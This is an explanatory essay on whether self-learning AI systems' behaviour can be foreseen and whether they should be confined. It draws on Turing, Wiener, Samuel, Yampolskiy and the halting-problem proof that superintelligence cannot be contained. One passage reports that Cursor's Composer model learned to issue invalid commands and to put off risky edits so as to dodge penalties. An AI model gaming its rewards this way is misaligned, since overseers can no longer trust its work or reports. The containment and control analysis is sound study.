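# Can the behaviour of self-learning AI systems be known in advance, and can they be confined until it is?

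## What is a self-learning system, and what would it mean to know its behaviour in advance?

A self-learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or experience, rather than from rules written by its makers. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, image generators, modern speech recognition and the parts of a self-driving car that detect pedestrians. People disagree about how much anyone can know of such a system's behaviour before it acts. One view is that experts cannot know it, and that the system should therefore be confined, able to affect the outside world only through permitted channels, until they understand its processes. Whether that view is right depends heavily on what "know" means, and to some extent on what "learning" means.

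### How training works

A programmer could write a junk-mail filter by hand, with rules such as "if the message mentions a lottery and the sender is unknown, move it to junk". Anyone could then work out what the filter will do with a message by reading the rules. Long programs do surprise their programmers, even though a person wrote every rule in them.

A learned filter starts as a general formula with adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. They collect messages that people have already sorted, run them through the formula and compare its answers with the right ones. An algorithm then changes each number slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds the filter sorts mail well, even though none of its code mentions lotteries.

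Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in the same way on a much larger scale. They have billions or even trillions of parameters, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers have no idea how to pick good values beforehand, so they start with random ones. They then give the model an enormous body of text and a simple objective, to predict the next word of any snippet. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word a little more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times.

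Let θ stand for all the model's parameters and L(θ) for its average prediction error. A basic training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is a small number that sets the step size. ∇L(θ) is usually estimated from a small batch of examples. Engineers choose the data, the objective L, the step size and the layout of the network, but they leave the values of θ, and in that sense what the system learns, to the training process.

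The internal structure arises the same way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, the early layers of an image model might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The model learns to detect edges without anyone programming it to, because doing so lowers the error.

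Developers have considerable influence over the result. After the first long stage of training, they usually refine the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. They alternate this with tests until the results meet their specification. Then they build ordinary software around the model, including filters that block some inputs and outputs, so a finished product combines learned behaviour with rules that someone wrote. But examples and rewards shape the model only indirectly, so developers find out what a round of training did by examining the model afterwards.

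Researchers can read every parameter of a finished model and record the activity of every internal component, but they still can't use those numbers to predict its response to a new prompt, as Quanta Magazine points out. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the work to gardening. One can water and weed, he said, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer that question for AI models by explaining their behaviour in terms of the computations inside them.

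### Systems that stop learning and systems that do not

The word "self-learning" can mislead here, because many systems that learned everything they do from data cannot change while in use. Most people who hear the word probably picture a machine that changes as they use it, and European law uses the term that way. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, separates AI from software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons", but reserves the phrase "self-learning capabilities" for a system's ability to change while in use.

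*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual life cycle of an AI model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once the developer freezes the weights, conversations with users do not change them. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is reading it from saved notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Until the developer releases a new version, the model people use has the same weights as the one evaluators tested.

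Continual learning, or learning that continues after release, removes that fixed point. The Oxford group imagines a coding assistant whose weights change each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Suppose many of its users are security researchers with legitimate questions about software flaws. After six months the assistant may have far more knowledge of how to exploit such flaws than it did when evaluators approved it, though nobody meant to teach it that.

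Systems can also fall between these two cases. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by where the effect of experience accumulates. It can build up within a single conversation and vanish at the end, persist in an external store of notes, or become part of the weights. They describe a system's output as a random draw from a distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the current input and z is the system's internal state, which covers past exchanges, stored memories and weights. In a fully frozen system z never changes, so the same question always draws from the same distribution. In all other systems z changes, and two copies of one product can come to behave differently because their users differ.

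Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that three recent models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. An outside tester presumably could not retrain these models, so the improvement probably came through context or notes. Researchers have broadened the term "continual learning" accordingly. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) applies it to the whole life of a model or agent, whereas the classical field focused mostly on how to train on one task after another without forgetting.

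The company Cursor also retrains its commercial coding model, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company gathers billions of tokens (short chunks of text) from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs its tests and releases the new version if nothing has got markedly worse. Strictly speaking, this produces a rapid series of frozen models, each tested briefly.

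The cycle has produced behaviour the company did not want. Composer works partly by issuing commands to other software, and the engineers at first discarded examples with invalid commands. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts were not penalised. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The engineers noticed and changed the rewards in both cases.

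### Five things one might want to know

"Knowing what the system will do" can mean at least five things, which range roughly from weak to strong. A self-driving car can illustrate all of them.

1. Average performance is the share of trips, over some typical mix of roads and weather, that the car completes safely. For language models the nearest equivalent is average prediction error, which developers estimate before training by means of scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate the error to the model's size, data and computing power.

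2. Capabilities are what the system can do when it tries or is asked. The car may be able to merge into fast traffic in heavy rain, whether or not it ever has occasion to.

3. Dispositions are what the system tends to do in given circumstances, such as giving way to a cyclist at an unmarked junction. Pacchiardi and colleagues call these propensities and count honesty and patterns of refusal among them.

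4. The exact next action is this turn of the wheel at this moment, or the precise words of the next reply.

5. A guarantee is a statement that holds for every input in a stated range, including the inputs nobody tested: on no road, in no weather, will the car exceed 100 kilometres an hour.

The order is loose. A guarantee about one property can hold even when nobody can predict the next action, just as a mechanical speed limiter works without any knowledge of where the driver is going. Knowing a system's dispositions is also much less than knowing its exact actions. Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that no profile of capabilities and propensities can fully predict behaviour, because researchers cannot know the underlying traits completely, the systems produce their outputs partly at random, and a remembered fact or an available tool can change what happens in a particular case.

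Randomness limits how accurately anyone can forecast a single event. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper proposing a research field devoted to forecasting AI systems' successes and failures, illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows the bias and says "70%" before every toss still has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which further study of the coin cannot reduce.

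The same paper questions whether exact actions are the right thing to predict. People often use AI to get an output they could not have produced themselves, and someone who could predict a generated speech word for word would have little need for the generator. Users want to foresee whether the result will be good or safe. Similarly, when a delivery robot fails to reach its destination, the paper considers explaining the failure afterwards less important than whether anyone could have foreseen it.

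### Six cars that succeed equally often

The paper's main example is six imaginary driving systems, A to F, which all have an average performance of 62.5% across roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are. The six are identical by the weakest of the five standards, and a buyer who saw only the averages would have no reason to choose one over another.

The cars fail under very different conditions. Car A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and a simple curve fitted to that quantity predicts its results well. Car B is similar, but its success depends on fog. Predicting the results of cars C and D requires both quantities. No simple formula based on winding and fog predicts the results of E and F well, and there may be no pattern to find.

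Knowing only the average success rate barely helps a passenger predict whether a given trip will succeed. Suppose each trip either succeeds or fails. A passenger who knows only the average will forecast 62.5% before every trip, for an expected squared error of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. A passenger who knows nothing and always forecasts 50% has an only slightly larger error of 0.25. If car A always succeeded on some routes and always failed on the others, a passenger who knew the route could get an error close to zero.

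*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns this into a definition. The unpredictability of a system is the lowest expected error that any forecaster in a given class can reach:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the forecast, v is what actually happened, S is a penalty such as the squared error, and the minimum is taken over all forecasters in the class. The choice of class matters because Car C looks unpredictable to someone who may use only one feature of the road but fairly predictable to someone who may use two. "Unpredictable" here describes a system together with the people and tools trying to predict it, so the description can change when they get better data or methods.

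Someone who can predict car A can also use it safely by avoiding the winding trips. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the conditions under which a system will predictably work its validity envelope, and recommends deploying systems only within it. This is a more modest aim than full verification, meaning success on every trip, which the paper considers no longer feasible for many AI systems. Predictability is not enough by itself, since a car that crashed on every trip would be perfectly predictable. The paper therefore looks for the best trade-off between how well a system works and how well people can predict when it will work.

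### Three kinds of control

Knowing in advance what a machine will do is one way to stay safe around it, and people can partly make up for not knowing by other means. Control by design puts the desired behaviour into the system before anyone switches it on. It depends most on knowing the machine's behaviour, because the designers must get things right in advance. NYU Stern's *How Can We Control Intelligent Systems No One Fully Understands* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's classic warning that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be quite sure of the purpose we put into it.

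Wiener's "if" allows for controlling a system by correcting it during use. An operator who can stop the system, reject its decisions or retrain it can tolerate some surprises, as long as someone notices the problem in time and the damage is reversible. Cursor's engineers controlled Composer this way when they changed its rewards.

Control by confinement, which researchers also call containment or boxing, limits what the system can reach. A simple example is running a program on a computer with no network connection. The operator needs to know less about what the system will do but more about the confinement, including every channel through which the system could affect anything outside. The people who read its output are one such channel. Real deployments usually combine all three kinds of control.

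### The argument for confinement

With these distinctions in hand, the case for confining self-learning systems comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Experts cannot foresee what a self-learning system will do.
2. A system whose behaviour nobody can foresee should not act freely.
3. People can confine such a system.
4. Study during confinement will make its processes known.

Therefore people should confine a self-learning system until they know its processes.

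The first premise comes in stronger and weaker forms. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author argue in the magazine Nautilus that controlling a superintelligent system would require being able to explain and predict its choices, and to verify both the explanations and the predictions. They say nobody can explain the decisions of today's systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a weaker claim. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, it says the way models acquire capabilities and behave is often "difficult to predict, even for developers". Neither claim makes clear which of the five kinds of knowledge is missing.

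The second premise is about what people ought to do, so experiments alone cannot establish it. It must also use "foresee" in the same sense as the first. The conclusion does not follow if the first premise is that experts cannot predict a system's exact next actions, while the second is that a system should be restricted because nobody knows its dispositions.

Premise 3 is a claim about engineering and about the people who run the confinement. Premise 4 is a forecast about research, and "processes" could mean either the computations inside the system or only a reliable account of when the system succeeds and fails. In the driving example, such an account doesn't require examining the car's internal workings. Premise 4 also limits how premise 1 can be read. If "cannot foresee" meant "can never foresee, however long they study", the confinement would never end, so it must mean "cannot yet foresee"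 for the argument to work.

Under continual learning, a system's weights keep changing after its release, so what researchers knew about it when confinement ended applies to an earlier set of weights.

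## Why might the makers of a learning machine be unable to foresee what it does?

People give two arguments that even the makers of a self-learning system cannot foresee what it will do. The first is that a machine that changes through experience may end up following rules its programmers never wrote, and they may not discover those rules until the machine has acted on them. The second is that if a system is smarter than the people trying to predict it, they cannot predict all of its decisions.

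### Orders and their consequences

Discussions of whether machines can surprise people often begin with Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing pointed out that her sentence does not contain the word "only", though readers have often taken it to mean that a machine can do only what people order it to do. He thought her remark reasonable, given the machines she knew about.

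Turing objected to a stronger claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He reported that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He thought the claim rested on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer can know every rule in a program and still need to do a lot of work to find out what the rules lead to. This is equally true of programs that don't learn, such as a junk-mail filter written by hand.

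Turing also explained what it would take to predict a machine completely. He described a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it. A small table gives the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting. Anyone who has the table, the starting position and a record of the lever settings can work out every later position. A digital computer is the same kind of device with far more states, about 2^165,000 for the machine then running at Manchester. A second computer with enough speed and storage could calculate those states, so in principle a copy can predict the original exactly.

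A machine's behaviour is much harder to predict from its replies alone than from its rules. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He could look up the rules, but he defied anyone else to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. At one reply every two seconds, an observer would see fewer than two in every million possible cases in a thousand years.

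Learning puts the maker of a machine partly in that observer's position. Turing expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, since a machine's rules should determine how it reacts whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, while the rules that learning changes are valid only temporarily. In a language model, the training algorithm corresponds to the fixed rules and the parameters contain the changeable ones. Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Schoolteachers, similarly, can often predict what their pupils will do while knowing very little about their neurons.

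The teacher's ignorance is partly due to how little a teacher may convey. Turing noted that if rewards and punishments are the only channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. A thousand verdicts of "right" or "wrong" carry at most a thousand bits, enough to pick out one of 2^1000 possibilities. A machine with many adjustable parts can have vastly more possible settings than that, and its initial structure, its other experience and chance determine which of the settings not ruled out by the verdicts it ends up with.

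### Understanding that arrives too late

The warning about machines whose operation we cannot interfere with comes from *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article based on a lecture Wiener gave in Chicago in December 1959. He held that machines can and do overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He was arguing against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He thought people inferred from this belief that they could always interfere with a machine humans had made.

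Wiener granted that people may well be able, in principle, to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build "sooner or later". But they might not understand it before the machine has done its work, or even "within any given number of years or generations". Their criticism of the machine would then come too late to matter.

His main evidence was a program that played checkers, or draughts. Arthur Samuel of IBM had described the program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Samuel could not have it search the whole game, which he estimated at 10^40 choices of moves. A machine that examined three choices every billionth of a second would still need 10^21 centuries. So the program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score of roughly this form:

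score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f measures some feature of the board, such as how freely a player's pieces can move, and each w is the weight the program gave that feature. The program chose its move assuming that the opponent would always try to lower the score.

Samuel supplied a list of 38 candidate features. The program used 16 at a time and replaced those that seemed to contribute least. In the tests, one version, Alpha, adjusted the features' weights as it played against another, Beta, which took over Alpha's scoring formula when Alpha did well enough. Samuel described the correct weights, and even their signs, as "unknown and unspecified" at the start. In one series, the program found after 13 or 14 games that many of the initial signs were wrong, so it had been scoring some good features of a position as bad, or bad ones as good.

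Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play a game better than the person who wrote its program. Wiener put the figure at 10 to 20 hours and concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. He added that players found the machines original in their tactics and even in how they came to weight their strategy.

Samuel could not have predicted which weights the program would settle on, and for a time he could not beat it, but he did control its goal. He pointed out that reversing the sign of the piece-advantage term would make it play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would then only make it better at losing them. The program's skill was also uneven in ways that nobody would have chosen. After 28 games it played the middle game well and openings poorly, and it still had not learned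 how to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

Wiener cared more about what happens while a machine is running. He argued that an off switch is of little use to an operator who does not know when to press it, and compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because the body sends back no information about its position. He also suggested that the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt, because unsaleable stock piles up before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

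One can put his argument as an inequality. People can prevent a harm by intervening only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible.

Learning lengthens the time people need to understand a machine, because nobody wrote down the rules it now follows, and the machine's speed can shorten the time they have before it acts. Samuel's program took about 30 seconds over a move and only a game was at stake, so he could safely run it while understanding very little of its play. Slowing a machine down can therefore make it safer even if nobody understands it any better.

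Wiener's argument gives some support to confining a system until its makers understand it, since confinement postpones any irreversible effects. But understanding the system may take generations, and it would have to stay confined for that long.

### Whose intentions come out

Samuel published a refutation of Wiener in the journal *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). A machine's apparent intentions, he argued, are either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. He also wrote that, "Wiener to the contrary", nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*).

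This is a good reply to anyone who fears that a machine will acquire purposes that nobody gave it, because Samuel could truthfully say that his program played to win because he had instructed it to. Wiener had partly invited the reply by comparing intelligent machines with clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, which suggests that the machines have a will that rivals ours.

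The reply is much weaker against the argument about foresight. A subsidiary intention can follow from a programmer's rules without the programmer realising it, and to suppose otherwise is the fallacy Turing described. Cursor's engineers chose the rewards that taught their coding model to put off risky edits, but they discovered the habit only afterwards.

Samuel's explanation of why his program beat him also supports most of Wiener's argument. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long Fortune article, Burck (1964) reports that Samuel insisted the machine used no technique unknown to people. Its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Wiener was worried about operators in just this position, who need years to check what a machine does in seconds.

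In *God and Golem, Inc.*, finished in 1963, Wiener argued that the designer of a learning machine need not have foreseen all of its new habits, even though the designer had "in one sense" built in all of its unexpected intelligence. His example was Samuel's checkers program, which for a considerable period beat Samuel rather consistently. If Samuel had foreseen the program's new habits, Wiener reasoned, he should have had no difficulty in defeating it.

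Losing to a machine does not prove that one failed to foresee its play. A player who follows the known best policy at noughts and crosses is completely predictable and still never loses. Samuel was also, by his own account, no checkers expert at the start, and Wiener reported that Samuel could win again after some further instruction and practice. Wiener's more modest conclusion still holds, which is that Samuel had written the learning procedure but did not know in advance what habits it would produce.

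The surprises also included mistakes. The historical study *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* examines a game the program won against a human player named Nealey, and calls one of the program's moves a "terrible blunder" that would have let Nealey draw. Nealey missed the chance, and the study says nobody had pointed out the mistake in the literature before. The correct criticism therefore came long after the game, and the machine's reputation had benefited in the meantime.

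Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that artificial intelligence was neither a myth nor a threat to man. Nearly two decades later, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears largely unjustified, and in a draft of those comments he complained of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He may well be right to blame people, since the bottle factory's owner did choose the wrong instruction. But holding the owner fully responsible does not settle whether anyone could have foreseen the bankruptcy.

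Burck reports that Samuel recognised an "apparent exception" to his case against Wiener. People might one day build a machine as complex as the brain, and it would act independently of them. Researchers were already building what Burck called "self-learning" or "adaptive" machines, whose connections grew stronger automatically after successful responses. The best known was the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had taught to recognise letters and numbers. But Samuel thought a reasonable facsimile of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He added that the odds would improve only as people understood thinking better, and that their control would grow with that understanding.

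Nobody has built a facsimile of the brain, but the neural networks behind today's chatbots descend from those adaptive machines. Their makers did not first have to understand how a mind works, or even how the finished network works. Samuel's own program used a readable formula, and he had chosen most of its terms himself. He expected that people would have to understand how a machine worked before they could make it capable, which would have kept them in control. Training has largely removed the need to understand it first.

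Samuel also wrote in his refutation that anyone who disagrees with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI research, came close to accepting the second belief. In Burck's account, they argued that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes supply the initial program and experience supplies the rest. On that view, genes and experience have also "put in" everything in a grown child, yet few parents would claim to have foreseen how their child turned out.

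### Predicting someone smarter

The argument from ability applies regardless of how a system came to be. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which steps an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even when we know its ultimate goals. He offers a proof by contradiction that superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person, is unpredictable in this sense.

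1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But by definition a superintelligence is smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.
5. Therefore no person can accurately predict its decisions.

A person who could correctly predict the system's action in every situation could act on those predictions and do everything the system would have done. If being smart simply means choosing such actions, that person is as smart as the system. The proof is valid under that reading, provided the person makes the predictions unaided and fast enough to use them.

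Each of those conditions is open to challenge. Turing's second computer is one way round the proof. A person who runs a copy of the system with the same inputs and random numbers does not need to be clever to find out what the original will do. Yampolskiy could correctly reply that the person and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence, but then the limit applies only to people working without such tools. Running a copy of a dangerous system may also be dangerous.

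The argument also depends on speed. Suppose a person could correctly work out each of the system's decisions but needed a year to do it. Most people would not call that person as smart as a system that decides in a second, so step 3 fails and the contradiction disappears. Prediction in time to be useful remains impossible, which brings the argument back to Wiener.

The proof is limited most by the words "for every h", because it rules out only a person who predicts all of the system's decisions correctly. Someone might still predict 99% of them, or every important one, without being able to match the system everywhere. A superintelligence presumably answers "4" when asked to add two and two, and predicting that takes no special talent. Yampolskiy accepts part of this, writing that unpredictability does not make better-than-random statistical analysis impossible, but does place a general limit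 on how well it can do.

Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and predicted. Turing's small program for sixteen-figure numbers is a counterexample, since it was unpredictable to an observer but had practically no intelligence. According to a passage Yampolskiy quotes from the website Arbital, an AI that is less competent than a human overall may still use strategies nobody expects, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle. Superior ability is therefore one of several sources of unpredictability. The proof applies to systems smarter than any person, so it doesn't show that a system is unpredictable merely because it learned.

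### Knowing the result without the moves

Yampolskiy's own examples of superior players are Deep Blue, a chess computer, and AlphaZero, a program that plays Go. The developers did not know which move their system would make at each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win with whatever moves were available, and both systems did win.

Suppose a strong chess engine is playing a beginner. A spectator who could predict each of the engine's moves could play as well as the engine. That part of Yampolskiy's proof is correct. But even a spectator with no skill at chess can predict with great confidence that the engine will win. Many sequences of moves lead to a win, and the engine is good at finding one, so the prediction depends little on which one it finds.

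Let a be the course the game takes, g(a) its result, and H uncertainty in bits. Then H(g(a)) ≤ H(a). Because the full sequence of play determines the result, nobody can be more uncertain about the result than about the sequence, and the gap can be large. If the engine has eight equally attractive ways to win and the spectator has no idea which it will choose, the spectator has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the course of play and none about who wins. Writers on Arbital, whom Yampolskiy quotes, call this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As the other agent gets smarter, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

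A spectator can be sure that an engine will win only if it is clearly stronger than its opponent. Fairly good amateurs who played Samuel's program partway through its early training called it "tricky but beatable", and nobody could have been sure of the result of those games. The spectator must also know the engine's goal. The rules of chess define that goal, but Yampolskiy points out that outside games people may know a system's goal only vaguely, as with "make the world better". He adds that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state, and that most of them are unsafe or have harmful side effects. People can therefore know that a system will succeed without knowing what it will damage on the way. Wiener, for example, imagined a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival.

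One can sometimes set a limit on the outcome without forecasting the other side's choices at all. Wiener's book describes games such as noughts and crosses in which people know the best policy in every detail, so that a player who follows it will always at least draw. Let s be the player's policy, a everything the opponent might do, and u(s, a) how well the game turns out for the player. The result the player can guarantee is

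v = max over s of min over a of u(s, a).

The minimum covers every action the opponent can take, including those the player could never have thought of. A person who knows the policy can therefore draw with a superintelligence at noughts and crosses without knowing where it will put its next mark.

Someone who cannot predict all of a system's actions may therefore still be able to bound what those actions lead to. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever" make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. His proof alone does not establish that impossibility, because he would also have to show that no bound can rule out every harmful outcome.

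Whether such bounds exist depends largely on how well people know the domain. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that we understand the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. The opposing argument starts from rich, partly known domains, with human psychology as the standard example. Earlier discoveries of how to influence people have often been surprising, so a list of everything a clever system might say to someone, and what might follow, is likely to be incomplete. Proponents of this argument also point out that people in the tenth century could not have listed the options available in the twentieth, although people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. On this view, a system with a few well-understood controls is much easier to bound than one that talks freely with people.

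### Processes without a shortcut

Computational irreducibility, as the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls it, is another reason to doubt that makers can foresee what their machine will do. As Yampolskiy summarises the idea, nobody can predict the complex behaviours of some programs without running them. This limit does not depend on whether a program learns or is intelligent.

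The position of Turing's wheel can be predicted by a shortcut. If nobody touches the lever, the wheel's position after n seconds depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 3. Since 1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 1, one can quickly calculate that the wheel will be one click on from its starting position after a million seconds. An irreducible process has no such formula, so finding its state after a million steps takes about a million steps of work. Many of the usual examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells in which each cell repeatedly changes according to a simple rule based on its own state and those of its neighbours.

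Irreducibility concerns how much computation an answer takes, whereas the halting problem and Rice's theorem concern questions that no single procedure can answer correctly for every program. Someone who wants to know what an irreducible process will do can still run it, or run a copy on a faster machine and get the answer first. This is fairly practical for a frozen language model, because a copy given the same prompt, stored notes and random numbers should give the same reply, barring small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic. Predicting the reply is harder when the prompt depends on what somebody will type next week, or when the weights will have changed by then.

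The idea also applies to exact, detailed behaviour, but people often want to know something coarser. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who built simplified versions of irreducible cellular automata that reproduced the originals' large-scale behaviour while ignoring the small-scale details. They found that some irreducible processes become predictable at that level, and a few even become reducible. Similarly, an engineer can forecast the pressure in a boiler without tracking individual molecules.

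None of this shows that any particular learned system is irreducible, or that it has a useful coarse description. Some hand-written programs can be predicted only by running them, while some learned ones, such as a filter that relies on a single word, are easy to predict. Researchers have to look for regularities in a large network's behaviour and test whether they hold.

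## Is there a mathematical proof that such behaviour cannot be known?

Wiener feared that people would understand a machine too late, and Yampolskiy argues that they may not be clever enough to predict it. Neither argument rules out that someone faster or cleverer could succeed. Several researchers have offered a proof that nobody, however clever they are or however long they study, can have a general method for telling dangerous programs from safe ones. The proof is sound, but it rules out only a method that works for every possible program, and people who worry about an AI system usually want to know about that one system.

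### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run for ever, such as one that counts upwards from 1 with no instruction to stop. The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly works out, in finite time, whether the program will stop. Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such procedure, and the logician Alonzo Church independently reached the same conclusion.

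Simply running the program is not enough. If it stops, that settles the matter, but if it is still going after a million steps, it may stop on the next one or never. A halting checker would have to get the answer some other way, and Turing's argument shows that any checker must fail on at least one program:

1. Suppose someone has a checker H that is always right.
2. Use H to build another program, G. When G receives the text of a program p, it runs H to find out whether p stops when p's own text is the input. If the answer is "stops", G goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", G stops.
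3. Now give G its own text. If H's answer is "stops", G loops for ever. If the answer is "runs for ever", G stops.
4. H is wrong about G either way, so no checker is always right.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare H to a librarian whose catalogue states whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up the entry for their own book and does the opposite of what it predicts, so the librarian cannot get that entry right, even if they know a great deal about books.

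Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly for every case in finite time. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that whether a program has a given property is undecidable if the property meets two conditions. The property must depend only on the program's behaviour, meaning which output it gives for each input, and it must be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and some do not. Examples include whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set. The theorem does not cover the number of instructions in a program, which depends on how the program is written and can simply be counted.

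Both theorems are about Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory and time. Real computers are limited in both, and several of the replies below depend on this difference.

### A program that does harm only if another one stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied these ideas to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They imagined a function Harm(R, D) that correctly decides whether running a program R on an input D will harm people. For an AI acting in the world, D is the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), would use the result to block R if it is harmful and let it run otherwise.

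To show that nobody can write Harm, they described a short program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, and does two things in order: it runs T on I, and then it carries out some action that harms people. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone itself. If T never stops, HaltHarm never gets to its second instruction. So

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true exactly when T halts on I.

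Anyone with a working version of Harm could therefore solve the halting problem by applying it to HaltHarm with the right T and I. Nobody can solve the halting problem, so no procedure can sort all programs into harmful and harmless.

This proof does not depend on learning. A person could write HaltHarm by hand in a few lines, and the theorem applies equally to hand-written software and trained networks. It therefore gives no reason to confine self-learning systems in particular. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use smartphones every day with no proof that launching an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. Separately from the theorem, they doubt that this practical confidence carries over to a superintelligence, partly because learning makes it harder to assume anything about a system's eventual behaviour.

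Extending the proof from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence requires further assumptions. The superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and the state of the world must be able to supply it with any input such a machine could take. It must also be capable of at least one harmful action. Under these assumptions, predicting whether it will do harm is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop.

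Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable if some strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocks everything fails the second condition, so the theorem does not rule out total isolation, for example in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Alfonseca and colleagues set isolation aside because it would mean giving up the system's benefits. The theorem also does not rule out an over-cautious checker that blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones.

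The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), is a little more guarded. Its abstract calls "total containment" impossible, where the earlier one said only "containment". The paper also supposes a perfect enclosure in which experts test the system to decide whether to let it out, which is very close to the argument for confinement. The theorem means that no test can give these experts the right answer for every system they might enclose, though they may still find one that works for the system they have. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, in the best case, people will have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero.

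Others have drawn much stronger conclusions. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider uses this theorem, among other arguments, to conclude that such control is impossible and that resources should go to monitoring and risk management. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) makes the broader claim that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably.

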